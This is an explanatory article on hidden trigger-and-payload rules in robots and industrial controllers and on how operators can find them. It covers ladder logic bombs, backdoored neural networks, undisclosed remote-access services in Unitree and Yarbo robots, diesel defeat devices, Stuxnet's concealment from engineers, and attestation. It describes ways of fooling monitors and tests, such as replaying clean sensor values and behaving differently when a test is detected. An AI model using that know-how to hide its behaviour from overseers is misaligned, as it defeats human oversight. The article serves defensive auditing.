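# Hidden conditional instructions in robots: how an operator can read and verify what a machine obeys

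## What is a hidden conditional instruction, and where in a robot can it sit?

A hidden conditional instruction is a rule that changes what a machine does when a certain condition holds, and that nobody has told the machine's operator about. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the machine and is responsible for it, usually without having written its software. A factory may buy a robot arm from one company and the program that moves it from another, and a hospital may run a delivery robot for years without seeing its code. Every hidden conditional instruction has a trigger, which is a condition such as a date, a place or a sensor reading, and a payload, which is what the machine does in response, such as stopping, moving too fast or displaying a false temperature. Until the trigger condition is met, the machine works as its manual describes. Analysts in Poland found conditions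 of this kind in the software of passenger trains.

A related, older term in computer security is "backdoor". Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define it as something that an implementer puts into a system on purpose, that the user does not know about, and that undermines the security the user expects. They divide it into four components: an input source (where a value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock), a trigger, a payload, and a privileged state in which someone has access they should not have. A hidden conditional instruction needs no privileged state, since an arm that stops on a set day gives nobody access to anything. It also needs no bad intention. Thomas and Francillon report that many manufacturers regard the backdoors in their products as accidents, leftover debugging functions or a convenient way to update settings. An operator who has the code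 can often see what a rule does, but much less often why somebody put it there, so it is easier to test whether a rule was disclosed than whether it was meant to do harm.

Thomas and Francillon treat a system as a finite state machine, which is a set of states and a function δ(s, σ) that gives the next state for each state s and condition σ. They distinguish the machine the developer has in mind, the one that actually exists, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by studying the system. A hidden conditional instruction is a transition that the actual machine has and the expected machine lacks. An analyst who wants to detect it must reconstruct the trigger, the payload, the step from one to the other, and some way of reaching the trigger. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for robots. Nearly every robot has a routine that stops the arm, so finding that payload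 is not enough, and the analyst must also find the condition that leads to it.

### Triggers and payloads

The clearest catalogue of triggers comes from factory and utility equipment. Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017), in *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, studied programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors, run a control program and set motors and valves in a repeated cycle. They wrote several hidden rules for such controllers and tried them at a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. They describe four types of trigger:

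- A particular input. The rule acts when one reading takes a chosen value, for example when the water in a tank reaches a certain level.
- A sequence of inputs. Several readings have to arrive in a set order, and no effect is visible until the whole sequence has come in.
- A timer. The rule acts when a count runs out, which can take days.
- An internal state. The rule acts when the program itself reaches some condition, such as a particular fault code. Whoever writes this kind needs a thorough knowledge of the rest of the program.

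Places and dates fit the same scheme. A position from a satellite receiver is a particular input. A date comes from the machine's own clock, so Govil and colleagues class a rule that turns off a pump at midnight as internally triggered.

Their payloads range from obvious to nearly invisible. One halts the controller. Another falsifies sensor readings, so that the control program and the people at the monitors both work from wrong numbers. A third only records data about the plant, without disturbing anything. The added logic raised the controller's use of program and data memory by only 2.6 to 4.1 per cent, so an operator who watches for a sudden jump in program size would see little change.

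### The layers of a robot, from the task plan down to the processor

A robot runs many programs at once, and different people write them. To trace how a fault spreads, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers: the physical parts; the operating system, drivers and messaging software; the algorithms that perceive, plan and control; and the cloud services that supply training, data and updates. For finding a hidden rule, it is more useful to divide the robot by who wrote each part and whether the operator can see it, which gives six places to look.

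The top level is the task plan or prompt, which states what the robot should do. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that takes requests in ordinary language, plans the steps and hands the movements to a separate model. The developer who sets up the robot writes the prompt and lists the functions the planner may call. A conditional rule at this level would be an English sentence. An operator who wrote the prompt can read it, but one who bought a finished robot depends on the supplier to show the prompt.

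In newer robots, a trained network sits below the plan. A developer chooses the data and the training method, and training produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of written rules. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three networks that work at different speeds. The slowest interprets scenes and language, the next sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and the fastest keeps the body balanced with 1,000 commands a second. This last network has about 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of C++ code. The network is harder to audit, because a team could read the code, but no single parameter contains a condition. A developer can still plant a trigger among the parameters. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a network with such a trigger as one that gives a chosen wrong answer for any input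 containing the trigger.

Often the operator does not have the numbers. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the Gemini Robotics 2.5 system runs on cloud servers, though Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* also lists a lighter movement model for use on the robot itself. Many machines have no such layer. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that five million industrial robots of all kinds were in operation in 2025. An arm that repeats one weld all day can do so with written code alone.

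Control logic is the program that turns sensor readings into commands to motors and valves. The plant's engineers or a contractor write it. On PLCs they often use ladder logic, a graphical language in which each rule is a rung between two vertical lines. Of the places where an instruction can hide, control logic is the easiest for the operator to read, because the maker's programming software can copy it from the controller to a laptop and display it. But on the Rockwell Automation controller that Govil and colleagues examined, anyone who could reach the controller by network or USB cable could replace the logic, and the controller did not check where the new version came from.

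Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware; in a PLC it also interprets the control logic. The manufacturer writes it and ships it as machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. Govil and colleagues could always copy the running firmware over a USB connection, so the operator may well be able to obtain it. Reading it is harder, because firmware for connected devices typically arrives without the source code and development records that would help in vetting it, according to *ROSA* (2025). The Rockwell controller did have a safeguard at this level, and it rejected firmware whose certificate the researchers had forged. But a valid signature establishes only that the manufacturer issued the file, so it offers no protection against a rule that the manufacturer put in.

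Configuration data are the values that the programs look up, such as speed limits, calibration constants, the borders of a work area and service dates. The manufacturer sets some of them and the installer sets others, and the operator normally sees those that appear in a settings menu. This layer is easy to overlook because it contains no instructions, but it can contain the number that a program uses in a comparison. "If the reading equals the limit, stop" looks like an ordinary safety rule in the code, but its effect depends on the stored limit. An auditor who checks only the code may therefore pass a rule after seeing only half of it.

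The processor is the lowest layer. A chip company designs it, and an operator has no practical way to inspect its circuits. A rule could also arrive at this level as a file, because some robots drive their motors with field-programmable gate arrays, chips that configure their circuits from data loaded at start-up. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, lists signed start-up files as one defence against someone rewriting those chips.

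### One rule as source code, assembly and bytes

People use "instruction set" in two senses. Strictly, it is the list of operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another address. The chip designer publishes that list, and it is the same for every machine with that kind of processor, whether the machine is a wheelchair or a welding arm. Loosely, it means all the instructions a particular machine follows, which is what an operator wants to read. To read those instructions at their lowest level, the operator needs to know the processor's operations.

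Take the rule "if the reading equals 12, stop the arm". A programmer might write it like this in the language C:

```c
int32_t reading;       // wrist force, in newtons
if (reading == 12)     // limit for the test bench
    stop_arm();
```

This is source code, the form that people write and read. The text after each pair of slashes is a comment, a note for other programmers. The type `int32_t` makes the compiler treat the reading as a whole number, positive or negative, held in 32 bits.

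A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. Suppose it has put the reading in r0, one of the processor's small internal stores, and the routine for stopping the arm begins at address 0x100 (0x marks a number in base 16). For a small Arm processor, the rule can then become three instructions. They are shown here with the bytes in memory on the left and the same instructions on the right in assembly, a notation that gives each machine instruction a short readable name.

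```
address   bytes           assembly
0x000     0C 28           cmp  r0, #12
0x002     01 D1           bne  0x008
0x004     00 F0 7C F8     bl   0x100
```

The first instruction subtracts 12 from the reading, records whether the result is zero and discards the result. The second jumps past the third if the reading is not 12. The third calls the routine that stops the arm. The bytes follow from published tables. *CMP (immediate)*, a reference page for the compare instruction, gives the short form as the five bits 00101, three bits for the register and eight for the value. Register 0 and the value 12 give 00101 000 00001100, which is 280C in base 16, and the processor stores the lower byte first. ARM's data sheet for its ARM7TDMI processor gives similar patterns for the jump and the call. In the pair 01 D1, the D indicates a conditional jump, the 1 after it means "not equal", and the 01 encodes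 the distance.

The whole rule occupies eight bytes: 0C 28 01 D1 00 F0 7C F8. The number 12 is still there, as 0C, but the word "reading", the newtons and the test bench are gone. `stop_arm` has become a distance to an address. The type is also missing, because a test for equality compiles to the same compare instruction whether or not the number can be negative. Someone who reads these bytes correctly learns that the program calls something when some value is 12.

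Manufacturers can reduce the loss by shipping a symbol table, which links addresses to the names of functions and variables. They can also strip the program. *SK2Decompile* (2025) explains that stripping removes the symbol table and the debugging information that links machine code to source lines, and that the program runs without either.

Two kinds of tool go back up the ladder. A disassembler turns bytes into assembly, almost one instruction for one. A decompiler attempts more and produces an approximation of source code; *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) names IDA Pro, Binary Ninja and the open-source Ghidra as current examples. Where names are missing, the decompiler makes them up. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) cites `FUN_0013a1f0` for a function and `param_1` for a variable, and *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives `undefined4` as a placeholder for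 a type that the tool could not determine. The eight bytes would come back as something like this:

```c
if (param_1 == 0xc) {
    FUN_00000100();
}
```

The result is far easier to follow than the bytes (0xc is hexadecimal for 12), but *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that decompilation does not in general recover the original program. It rebuilds a readable version from whatever information is left and aims to keep the behaviour the same. Real programs are also harder to read than this example. A compiler may copy the body of one function into another to save time, so that the rule no longer has its own function. It also replaces the named fields of a data record with numerical offsets.

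A compiler can rearrange a comparison or express it differently, but if it dropped the condition, the machine would no longer follow the rule. The condition therefore remains somewhere in the code or its data, available to anyone who has both and can read them.

### Why ordinary testing misses such a rule

Someone who examines the code without running it can find the comparison with 12 even if no reading of 12 has ever occurred. A tester who runs the code and watches the robot sees the arm stop only if the reading happens to be 12 during the test. Ordinary acceptance tests take a machine through its normal work, during which a hidden rule isn't triggered.

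Whether a tester can instead try every value depends on how many there are. A 32-bit value can take 2³² = 4,294,967,296 forms, only one of which might be the trigger. At 1,000 cases a second, the rate at which Figure's fastest network sends commands, trying them all takes about 50 days. One day of trying values at random would find the trigger with a probability of about 2 per cent. If the rule requires two such values at once, there are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ cases, and a full search takes about 585 million years.

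More computers shorten the time, up to a point. The robotics company Figure trained its balancing network in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. The table shows the time needed by one machine and by 200,000 simulated copies, each running 1,000 cases a second.

| What the trigger depends on | Possible cases | One machine | 200,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 12-bit sensor reading | 4,096 | 4 seconds | 1 millisecond |
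| One 32-bit value | 4,294,967,296 | 50 days | 21 seconds |
| Three 12-bit readings in a set order | 68,719,476,736 | 2.2 years | 6 minutes |
| Two 32-bit values | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years | 2,900 years |

In the top row, many sensors deliver only a few thousand distinct readings, so a tester who tried them all would find any rule that depends on a single reading. No one can test every possibility in the bottom row. For the rows in between, what is feasible depends heavily on who is testing. A manufacturer can run thousands of copies in simulation, while an operator usually has only the robot itself and no version of its software that runs elsewhere.

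The table also understates the difficulty of testing, because its figures are based on cases that each take a thousandth of a second and a payload that is easy to see. A timer that runs for ten days takes ten days to test unless the tester can speed up the clock. An internal state may arise only after a long history of earlier events. If the payload only copies data to a memory card, the tester could hit the trigger and still record a pass. By contrast, an analyst who finds the comparison in the code can read the value there and needs only one run, with the reading set to 12, to see what the call does.

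## Which undocumented functions have been found in robots in use?

Since 2025, security researchers have described undocumented functions in three kinds of commercial robot. A robot dog and a line of garden robots each had a function that let strangers take control remotely, and a humanoid regularly sent reports on its condition to servers in China. All three functions ran whenever the robot was switched on or online, so the researchers could find them by examining network connections and the robot's files. The findings do not show that the manufacturers meant harm, and some of the functions look more like the result of carelessness.

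### The remote-access tunnel in the Unitree Go1

The Go1 is a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics and costs less than $4,000 in the United States. In 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that it came with a tunnel service, a program that connects the robot to an internet server through which people elsewhere can reach it. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the service starts when the robot detects an internet connection, if a certain variable is enabled. The service uses CloudSail, a product for legitimate remote management from another Chinese company, Zhexi Technology.

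Anyone with the API key, a password that programs use to identify themselves, could control every robot on the tunnel network and watch through their cameras. Makris and Finisterre wrote their own tool to do this and reached the web interface and live camera pictures of active robots without logging in. According to CloudSail's data, 1,919 devices had connected at some point, but only two were still active. All 1,919 had been exposed, but the count does not show that anyone broke into them.

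Unitree had not told owners about the service. Makris and Finisterre advised owners to take the robot off their networks permanently and check their logs for signs of a break-in. They could not tell why the service was there. Unitree might have wanted it only for China, or might have planned to sell remote control and never finished the product, since there was an incomplete payment page for tunnels. The researchers also wondered whether the page was an excuse in case somebody noticed. SecurityWeek's article contains no reply from Unitree or mention of a fix.

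### Status reports from the Unitree G1

Makris and Finisterre suspected that Unitree's humanoids might contain a similar tunnel. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) later reported a different undisclosed function in one of them, a G1 belonging to the security company Alias Robotics. Within five seconds of start-up, two background programs connect to servers in China and stay connected. One manages software updates. The other has a setting that makes it report the robot's state every 300 seconds.

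Encryption hides these reports from anyone watching the network, so Mayoral-Vilches captured the data inside the robot, just before it was encrypted. A sample report contained battery voltages, body tilt, motor positions and temperatures, running programs and memory use. A manufacturer could want all of this for ordinary fault diagnosis.

Mayoral-Vilches goes further and describes the G1 as a surveillance platform, because it also has microphones, a depth camera and software that could stream video to the cloud. The captured data support a narrower claim, because the robot sent far too little to the two servers to have streamed video to them during the capture. In ten minutes it sent 187,378 bytes to one and 27,301 to the other, an average of about 2,900 bits a second, which is less than an ordinary phone call needs. It might stream video at other times, and its voice assistant has a separate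 connection to a third server. The reports were about 4.6 kilobytes each, so one every 300 seconds would account for only about 9 kilobytes in ten minutes. Either the robot reported more often than its setting implies or it sent something else as well.

Mayoral-Vilches found no consent notice, no privacy policy and no option to keep the data on the robot. A supervising program restarts the reporting service if someone stops it, and encrypted configuration files keep the owner from changing the server addresses. Mayoral-Vilches recovered the key to one layer of encryption in less than 0.02 seconds, because every G1 uses the same key, but could not break a second layer tied to each robot's hardware. The study rates the robot's security at B+ partly because of this encryption, which also prevents the operator from reading what the robot obeys.

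Mayoral-Vilches examined only one robot, but its configuration has one server address for China and a default for everywhere else, which suggests that Unitree set up the reports for all its customers. An operator can block the servers with a firewall or run the robot on an isolated network, but functions that need the connection will then stop working.

### The access route in Yarbo garden robots

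Yarbo sells robots that mow lawns and clear snow. Makris started with the company's Android app in March 2026 and moved on to the robot's own files in April. He worked with the security group AHA!, whose public notice, *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), describes an undocumented login service in firmware version 2.3.9. Whoever logs in gets full control of the robot's computer, and a relay makes the service reachable from the internet even when the robot is behind a home router.

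Logging in still requires a user name and a password, but according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), every robot had the same built-in password for its most powerful account. An attacker could read a robot's location and its owner's Wi-Fi password, and re-arm the mower after someone had pressed the emergency stop. Makris demonstrated the danger by having his own mower run him over.

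Owners could not turn the service off in the settings, and a factory reset did not remove it. If an owner deleted its files, the robot restored them during normal start-up. The Verge Today (2026) adds that each firmware update reset the password to the default, which undid the one precaution a technically skilled owner might have taken. Fox News reports that about 6,000 robots were affected, while a TechSpot headline gives 11,000.

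Makris contacted Yarbo on 12 April. In emails, the company first tried to reassure him that nobody could abuse the access route. AHA! published its notice on 7 May, and Yarbo later accepted that the core technical findings were accurate and began sending out fixes, as Fox News reports.

A new password is not enough to complete such a fix. AHA! asked Yarbo to remove the undocumented service, provide a documented way to log in, and ensure that updates and resets delete any remnants of the old service. An owner can test part of this by checking whether the robot still accepts connections on the service's port after an update. A closed port suggests that the service is gone but doesn't prove it, because the firmware could still contain a copy of the component, and this robot has restored it from there before. AHA! also advises owners to keep the robot on a separate part of the network and to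 watch for unexpected outgoing connections.

### Whether these robots had a trigger and a payload

In a loose sense, all three robots have a trigger and a payload. The Go1 opens the tunnel when it has an internet connection. The G1 sends data on a timer, much like the timers and silent recorders that Govil and colleagues wrote for industrial controllers. The Yarbo robots restore the login service when they start up.

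These triggers, though, occur in the first minutes of normal use. A tester who switches the robot on, connects it to a network and records the traffic will see at least the Unitree functions without trying billions of values. A rule that has no effect for months and then changes the machine's behaviour when a rare condition holds is harder to find. None of the three findings is such a rule. Analysts found conditions much closer to this in Polish passenger trains, which are not usually called robots.

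Robots may still contain such rules. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey by Surve and colleagues, who knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, but that statement covers only one type of robot and doesn't address rules that a manufacturer ships. Researchers can notice an open port or a regular stream of data, but a comparison in the control logic that has never come true produces neither. The known cases are therefore probably the ones that were easiest to notice.

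### Hidden functionality and the question of purpose

AHA! classes the Yarbo service as "hidden functionality", which is CWE-912 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The category covers functions that are undocumented, outside the product's specification, and not available through any interface obvious to users or administrators. A function can be classed this way without proof of why it exists. Makris and Finisterre took much the same position on the Go1, arguing that running such a service without telling the user was bad practice whether or not anyone had abused it.

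This works well for a login service but less well for the thousands of small conditions in control software, such as a correction that reduces motor current when a joint gets warm. Manufacturers rarely document them all, and few people would call them all concealed instructions. Another criterion is needed, and the English High Court had to choose one for car engines in 2026.

The case concerned diesel cars and nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases in their exhaust. Exhaust gas recirculation can reduce these gases by sending part of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. It can also increase fuel consumption and soot, so software adjusts it according to temperature, air pressure, speed and load. About 1.6 million claimants alleged that manufacturers had used software of this kind as a "defeat device", which European Union law prohibits with narrow exceptions.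 The law defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to change how emission control operates, and that makes it less effective in conditions to be expected in normal use.

On 10 July 2026, the judge, Cockerill (2026), read that definition narrowly in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*. Under this reading, a defeat device must sense some feature of the official emissions test, and it must operate with the purpose of making emission control work better when it senses the test than in other driving. Worse performance on the road does not by itself make something a defeat device.

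The claimants wanted a much broader rule. They argued that emission control had to work more or less the same outside the test as inside it, at any temperature from −15 °C to 40 °C, unless the engine was starting or both the engine and the safe operation of the car were at risk. Cockerill said that, under this rule, a car would contain a prohibited device even if its software reduced recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, and only at −10 °C. Every, or nearly every, diesel car of that generation would therefore contain one. At the other extreme, Cockerill thought that some manufacturers' approach came close to letting them do whatever they liked once a car had passed the test.

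In the Pan-NOx diesel emissions litigation, the claimants alleged that 20 sample vehicles contained about 40 prohibited devices, about seven of which detected the emissions test. They did not allege that any was the same as the Volkswagen software behind the 2015 scandal. Most of the allegations failed. According to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the adverse findings included a "split-injection" strategy in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars and a coolant temperature device that Mercedes removed with an update in December 2015. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that three of the 20 vehicles had a prohibited device. Dawn (2026) reported that Mercedes disagreed with the finding against it and that the owner of Peugeot and Citroën maintained that all its vehicles complied with the rules.

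The Mercedes device is the most instructive for someone who audits code. According to the claimants, the software made the engine warm up more slowly in the test than on the road. Other rules reduced recirculation once the engine was warm, but the engine stayed too cool during the test for them to take effect. Each part could pass for ordinary engine management, so an auditor who read the rules one at a time might well approve both and miss their combined effect.

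The number of defeat devices depends on how the term is defined. Cockerill also assessed the allegations on a broader reading, in case a higher court disagreed with the narrow one. Most still failed, often because the claimants had not proved that a device made emission control less effective, but the number of defeat devices rose and every lead manufacturer had at least one. For example, a Renault rule that cuts recirculation when the engine has to deliver high torque is lawful on the narrow reading and a defeat device on the broader one.

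A higher court may change the test. The claimants argue that it is too narrow and conflicts with rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Cockerill refused them permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so they must now ask the Court of Appeal for it. Their lawyers announced in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they intend to do so. In August, another judge refused to postpone the trial on damages against Mercedes, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court refuses claimants’ application to stay the NOx emissions litigation against Mercedes* (2026), a notice from barristers who act for the company.

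### What a condition in the code can prove

If a rule reduces recirculation when the air is colder than 15 °C, the manufacturer may have wanted to save fuel wherever the test did not measure emissions. But everyone at the trial accepted that recirculation has to fall at low and high temperatures, because otherwise combustion becomes unstable or the engine produces too much soot. They disagreed about where the limits should lie and how abruptly the software should act on them. The claimants' own summary shows that the original software in one Mercedes made no air-temperature reduction between 15 °C and 30 or 35 °C, and that an update widened this range to between 0 °C and 40 °C. The change suggests that the engine could tolerate the wider range, but does not show why the engineers first chose the narrower one.

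Such questions remained unsettled even with much more evidence than an operator will ever have. Mercedes says it disclosed more than 670,000 documents. The claimants asked the court to infer from the absence of company witnesses that Mercedes had reduced recirculation outside the test mainly for fuel economy and sporty performance. Cockerill refused because she found the proposed inferences far too wide and vague, but she left room for specific ones on particular issues.

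Even the effect of a condition can be hard to establish from code alone. Cockerill held that proving a device made emission control less effective would usually require test data as well as desk analysis. She also ordered large parts of a software expert's report to be struck out because they strayed into mechanical engineering. The expert still thought that nobody could properly address the software without the mechanics. He lost on procedure, but an operator auditing a robot should probably examine both, since a threshold of 12 newtons means little to someone who does not know how much force the wrist can bear.

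Purpose can still be established. Cockerill's definition refers to how a device "objectively operates", which seems to allow a court to judge purpose from the way the device works, without a confession or an internal memo. A temperature limit has many innocent explanations, but there are very few for a rule that makes the robot more careful when it detects the exact sequence of movements in an acceptance test.

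The Go1 falls between these extremes. Its unfinished payment page could be a remnant of an abandoned product or an excuse prepared in advance. Unitree's planning records might show which, but more of the robot's files probably would not. Makris and Finisterre could establish from the robot itself that the tunnel existed, when it opened and what a stranger could do through it, which was enough for an owner to disconnect the machine.

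## Is the code the operator reads the code the machine carries out?

An operator who finds no hidden rule in a program has checked only the copy on the screen. With most industrial controllers, that copy comes through the manufacturer's programming software on an engineer's computer. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, took control of the communication between this software and the controller to damage centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. An engineer who used an infected computer to read back the program from an infected controller saw a version without the worm's code.

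### How Stuxnet showed engineers a clean program

Engineers program these Siemens controllers with Step 7, a Siemens application for Windows that communicates with the controller only through one library file. The security company Symantec explains in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that Stuxnet renamed this file and replaced it with its own version. The replacement offered the same 109 functions and passed calls to 93 of them straight to the original file. It intercepted calls to the other 16, which included the functions that read, write and list the blocks of a controller's program. When an engineer opened an infected main block, the replacement returned the block without the added code. It also left Stuxnet's own blocks out of the list. If an engineer loaded a fresh copy of a main block, the replacement infected the copy on the way to the controller, so reinstalling the program from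 that computer did not remove the infection.

The added code had a trigger and a payload. Stuxnet selected controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from two particular manufacturers. After recording about 13 days of normal running, between 807 and 1,210 hertz, it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes lowering the frequency to 2 hertz and bringing it back up. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the two extremes as 84,600 and 120 revolutions a minute, compared with a normal 63,000.

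The two analyses agree that the control room staff would have seen normal speeds, but disagree about why. According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner thinks this is a common misconception and that the playback belonged to a second attack in the same code, which raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. He argues that the speed attack suspended the plant's own program, which stopped updating the controller's memory, so the displays kept showing the last normal values. Langner wrote later and had an older variant to compare, which gives his account some weight.

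The pressure attack left the plant's own program running in the controller but placed the attack code between that program and the sensors and valves. Once the attack began, the program received a looped 21-second recording of sensor values, and its commands no longer reached the valves. An auditor could have read the whole program correctly without learning what was moving the valves.

People could detect Stuxnet by other means. Symantec found that anyone who examined an infected controller from a clean computer could recognize the infection from the first instructions of two program blocks. Langner points out that a simple filename search on the engineer's computer would have found the renamed library.

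An operator therefore also has to check the software that displays the machine's program. If the operator suspects an intruder, reading the program on a second computer with a fresh installation of the manufacturer's software may be enough. That isn't enough if the operator suspects the manufacturer, because the software and the suspected rule would come from the same source. The operator then needs a way to read the program without the manufacturer's software, such as an independent reading tool or a direct copy of the memory chip.

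### Comparison with a reference copy

The simplest check compares the program in the machine with a trusted stored version. Govil and colleagues built a tool of this kind for the Rockwell controllers on which they had tried their hidden rules. It works as follows:

1. An engineer who changes a controller's program also sends the new version to a central store, over an encrypted connection and with personal login details.
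2. From time to time, someone exports the program that is running in the controller to a text file, using Rockwell's programming software.
3. The tool finds a serial number in this file and fetches the stored version with the same number.
4. It compares the two texts. If they are identical, the controller passes.
5. If they differ, the tool displays the differences and a person decides what they mean. An attack raises an alarm. An authorised newer version replaces the one in the store. In any other case, the controller gets the stored version back.

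A match proves that the exported program is the same as the reference copy, but how useful that is depends on where both came from. The export in step 2 uses the kind of route that Stuxnet corrupted. Govil and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that nobody has tampered with the operator's computer or the network traffic, and say that an operator with a compromised computer could not reliably verify any code. They also exclude attacks by insiders. A contractor who is authorised to change the program can add a hidden rule in step 1, and the tool will then protect that rule against removal.

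The same problem arises when the manufacturer delivers a robot with the rule already in it. A reference copy made on the day of delivery contains the rule, so later comparisons with that copy won't reveal it. An operator can learn somewhat more by comparing two robots of the same model and software version that came from different customers or production batches. A rule aimed at one buyer would show up as a difference, though many differences will be calibration values.

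This kind of comparison is still worth doing because it catches changes made after the reference date. The operator doesn't need to understand the code unless something differs, and then only needs to read the lines that changed. After reading a program carefully once, an operator can rely on that reading for as long as the comparisons find no differences.

### Hashes and signatures

Manufacturers often keep their firmware secret, so an operator does not always have a full reference copy. A cryptographic hash can take its place. It turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The manufacturer can publish this number without revealing the program, and the operator can recalculate it from the file in the machine.

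Hashes can also identify known malicious files. The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists the hash of the false Step 7 library, so a plant can check whether a file with the genuine library's name is the malicious one. This works only for exact copies, and the advisory warns that the hashes of two other Stuxnet files may vary. A list of good hashes is stricter, because any change to a file produces a mismatch.

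The hash has to resist deliberate forgery, and older ones no longer do. The Rockwell controller that Govil and colleagues examined uses SHA-1. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Forging a match for someone else's file is still far harder, because the forger cannot choose both files. But a manufacturer writes both the version it shows to an auditor and the version it installs, so an operator who wants protection against the manufacturer should insist on SHA-256 or an equally strong hash.

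A digital signature shows who made a file, which a hash alone does not. The manufacturer calculates the hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For the Rockwell controller, the manufacturer signs a certificate that contains the firmware's hash. During an update, the controller first checks the signature on the certificate. Once it has received the whole firmware, it calculates the hash and compares it with the one in the certificate. If either check fails, it rejects the update.

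A signature shows who issued the code but not what the code does. Yarbo, for example, could have signed its undocumented login service along with the rest of the firmware. The check also depends on the signing key staying secret. Stuxnet installed a Windows driver with a compromised signature from the chip company Realtek, and Langner describes how stolen certificates let the worm pass as legitimate driver software. An old version with a known flaw can also have a valid signature, and the machine may accept it unless it keeps a count of versions and blocks older ones.

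### Secure boot and attestation

Checking a signature during an update doesn't guarantee that the machine will load the same code the next time it starts, so secure boot repeats the check at every start. A small program that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory holds the manufacturer's public key or its hash. It checks the signature on the boot loader, the program that starts the rest, and runs the boot loader only if the signature is valid. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, which can then check the applications.

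If the first program has no faults and every later one checks its successor, each of these programs had a valid signature when it started. The chain often ends before the control logic or the configuration data, in which case somebody can still change a speed limit or a date without causing a check to fail. It also neither prevents nor detects an intruder's changes to a program in memory after start-up. Because the manufacturer normally chooses the key, secure boot accepts everything the manufacturer signs and can prevent an operator from installing a corrected program.

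Secure boot makes its decision inside the machine, and the operator sees only that the machine has started. Attestation gives the operator evidence from outside. A protected chip in the machine holds a private key and a register, a small store that software can add to but cannot set freely. Before each program starts, the one before it calculates its hash and adds this to the register. With H for the hash function and || for joining two values, three programs give:

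```
r1 = H(0  || hash of boot loader)
r2 = H(r1 || hash of operating system)
r3 = H(r2 || hash of control program)
```

The final value r3 depends on all three programs and on their order. If someone changes the boot loader, r1 changes, and so do r2 and r3. The control program cannot undo this later, because software can change the register only by hashing more data into it.

To check the machine, the operator's computer sends a random number it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with r3 and returns both with the signature. The operator's computer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that r3 has the expected value. Without the random number, an infected machine could return a report recorded while it was still clean, much as Stuxnet's pressure attack replayed 21 seconds of good sensor values.

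The result tells the operator which programs the machine loaded, if the first program measured them correctly and the key never left the chip. The second condition can fail when someone has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated machines by using equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between server processors and their memory. Anyone with such a key can sign any report. Robots don't usually run on server processors, but a robot on a factory floor is much easier to open than a machine in a data centre.

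For the many older controllers that have no protected chip, Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues proposed SWATT in 2004. The device calculates a checksum of its own memory in an unpredictable order while the operator's computer measures the time. An infected device would have to redirect some reads to a clean copy, and the extra instructions would slow it down. The method requires exact knowledge of the hardware and a connection with very steady timing. Other researchers later found ways around it.

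Even a perfect attestation report contains only hashes. Someone has to know which value of r3 is correct, and for a bought robot that is normally the manufacturer. Attestation, like a signature, therefore can't detect a hidden instruction that the manufacturer included.

### Whether the machine code came from the source code

Suppose the manufacturer lets an auditor read all of its source code, and the auditor finds no hidden instructions. The hash and the signature connect the machine to a file of machine code, but neither proves that the file was built from that source.

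In 2020, investigators found that intruders at the American software company SolarWinds had placed a program on the server that compiled its network management product. The program swapped one source file for another during compilation and then restored the original, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compiled product and delivered it to as many as 18,000 customers, whose computers accepted the signature as valid.

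In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could add a hidden rule whenever it translates a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, so the compiler could also recognise its own source code and add the whole mechanism to the new version. The mechanism can then be deleted from the source code, because each version of the compiler passes it on to the next. Someone who reads the source code of both the password program and the compiler will find no trace of the hidden rule. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects anyone from untrusted code.

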